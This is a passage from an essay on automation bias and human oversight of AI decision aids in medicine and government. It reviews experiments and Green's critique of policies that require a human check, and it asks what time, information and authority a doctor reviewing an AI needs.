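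By these standards, asking the doctor to explain herself only after a stroke is a poor way to improve her judgment, because the request comes late and concerns a bad outcome that even a good decision might not have prevented. A recommendation on the screen can make things worse if she thinks the hospital wants her to follow it, because she then knows her audience's view before she has formed her own. Having her write down her judgment and reasons before she sees the recommendation would come closer to the conditions Lerner and Tetlock describe, as long as someone sometimes reads the reasons in cases that went well.

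Experiments on automation give mixed results. Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students did a simulated flying task, half of them with a computer aid that alerted them to events. The aid failed to mention six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed about four of its six wrong instructions, although they knew that the gauges in front of them were always right. Even so, they responded correctly to more events overall, 89 compared with 84.

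Mosier, Skitka and colleagues then tested whether accountability reduced such errors among pilots of highly automated aircraft. Making pilots accountable had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, although they may have been more careful people to begin with.

*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports more encouraging results from a small experiment. In a simulated combat task, 52 students had to identify targets with an aid that was 60% or 80% reliable. Those with the less reliable aid made more errors, but the difference disappeared among students who were accountable for their performance.

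Cummings warns in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that a system can weaken its users' sense of moral agency and so erode accountability. A hospital therefore can't assume that naming a doctor as responsible will make her feel responsible, let alone make her better at finding the AI's mistakes.

### Oversight as an impossible task

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that many rules assign people a job they can't do. Green reviewed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by machines, some require that a person be free to override the machine, and some demand "meaningful" oversight without defining it.

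The argument has several steps:

1. Governments adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff.
2. They then ask the same staff to catch its errors, which is harder than making a prediction themselves.
3. Most studies find that people do this badly. They follow wrong advice and override good advice, and training and explanations don't reliably help.
4. The rule still reassures the public, so agencies can adopt algorithms that nobody would accept without a human check.
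5. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the person doing the checking.

One of Green's examples is the wrongful arrest of a Black man in Detroit after a facial recognition system produced a false match. The companies behind the technology blamed the people who used it, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and he and the companies had chosen to put it into use.

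In another example, Wisconsin's highest court ruled in 2016 that judges could consult a risk score when sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score is useless unless it changes some sentences.

The same criticism applies to an AI that declines to recommend. Saying that the AI only provides information is at least as reassuring as saying that a human makes the final decision. When the AI hands an ambiguous case to a doctor who has only the same chart, the handoff may do little more than give people someone to blame if the decision is wrong.

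One possible reply to Green is that some people do improve decisions, as the best 10% of judges did. Green also cites an evaluation of a child-welfare algorithm in Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of its errors. Measuring average accuracy may also undervalue a person who rarely improves a decision but occasionally stops a disaster. And the doctor doesn't have to predict strokes better than the AI to be useful, because she can ask what the patient fears most.

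Better design might also help. Green lists some promising ideas, including tools that support a decision without recommending one, asking people to decide before they see the algorithm's answer, training, and requiring written reasons and a supervisor's approval for overrides. Requiring reasons only for overrides could easily backfire by making it easier to agree with the algorithm, which may be part of why the judges Albright studied became more lenient. A hospital could avoid this by asking doctors to explain a random sample of all their decisions, including those where they agreed.

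Some official guidance treats decisions as automated if reviewers agree with the machine too often, but agreement is hard to interpret. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or stopped checking as closely, since the number of scans each of them read per month nearly doubled. Patient mortality didn't change, which is somewhat reassuring, but mortality may be too crude a measure to reveal missed clots or false alarms. If the radiologists had recorded their own readings before seeing the AI's, the hospital could tell which explanation was right.

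Green proposes holding institutions responsible before they adopt a system. An agency would have to publish a written justification for using the algorithm and evidence that the planned human oversight works, and win approval after public review. The more a decision depends on individual circumstances and conflicting goals, the more Green would leave it to people. The blood-thinner decision depends on both, so a public hospital following the proposal would need good evidence that a tool improves doctors' decisions before giving it to them.

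This seems right about where to start, though someone would still need to check individual cases. A hospital can approve a good system and still have a patient whose record omits four falls.

### What a reviewer needs

It is fair to hold a reviewer responsible only for errors she had a real chance to catch. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from a Georgetown University research center, traces automation bias to users, technical design and organizations. The reviewer controls only some of these causes. She needs time, information and authority to catch errors, and other people decide how much of each she gets.

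The hospital mostly controls how much time a doctor has to check an AI's output. Suppose a proper check takes six minutes and she sees 20 patients a day for whom it matters. She needs two extra hours a day. If the hospital gives her 20 minutes, she can check three or four cases properly or glance at all of them, and the hospital should not be able to claim later that she reviewed every one.

The company has most of the information, but the doctor needs to know how often the system is wrong for patients like hers, what data it lacks and why it abstained. She also needs to know what happened after her earlier decisions. Without that feedback, a doctor who overrides the system badly can go on doing so for years, believing she is one of the few who do it well.

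To have real authority, the doctor must be able to override the system, and also to order a test, call a specialist or delay the decision, without being penalized. If she notices that the system often ignores falls, she needs to be able to report this to someone with the power to fix the system or switch it off. EU law will require that people can override high-risk systems, but a doctor whose manager questions every override may still rarely use that power.

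Even a reviewer with all three may be unable to spot a subtle statistical error, so her responsibility should match what she can contribute. The company should answer for whether the 6% risk estimate is accurate. Whoever set the abstention rule should answer for which cases reach the doctor. The doctor should answer for checking that the record includes the falls, examining the patient and asking the patient what she wants.

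A hospital can test whether its doctors can do the checking it assigns them. It could put 50 cases with known errors into a realistic exercise, give doctors their usual time and tools, and count how many errors they catch. If they catch 45, it is reasonable to ask a doctor why she missed a similar error, but if they catch only five, the hospital should explain why it relied on her to find it.
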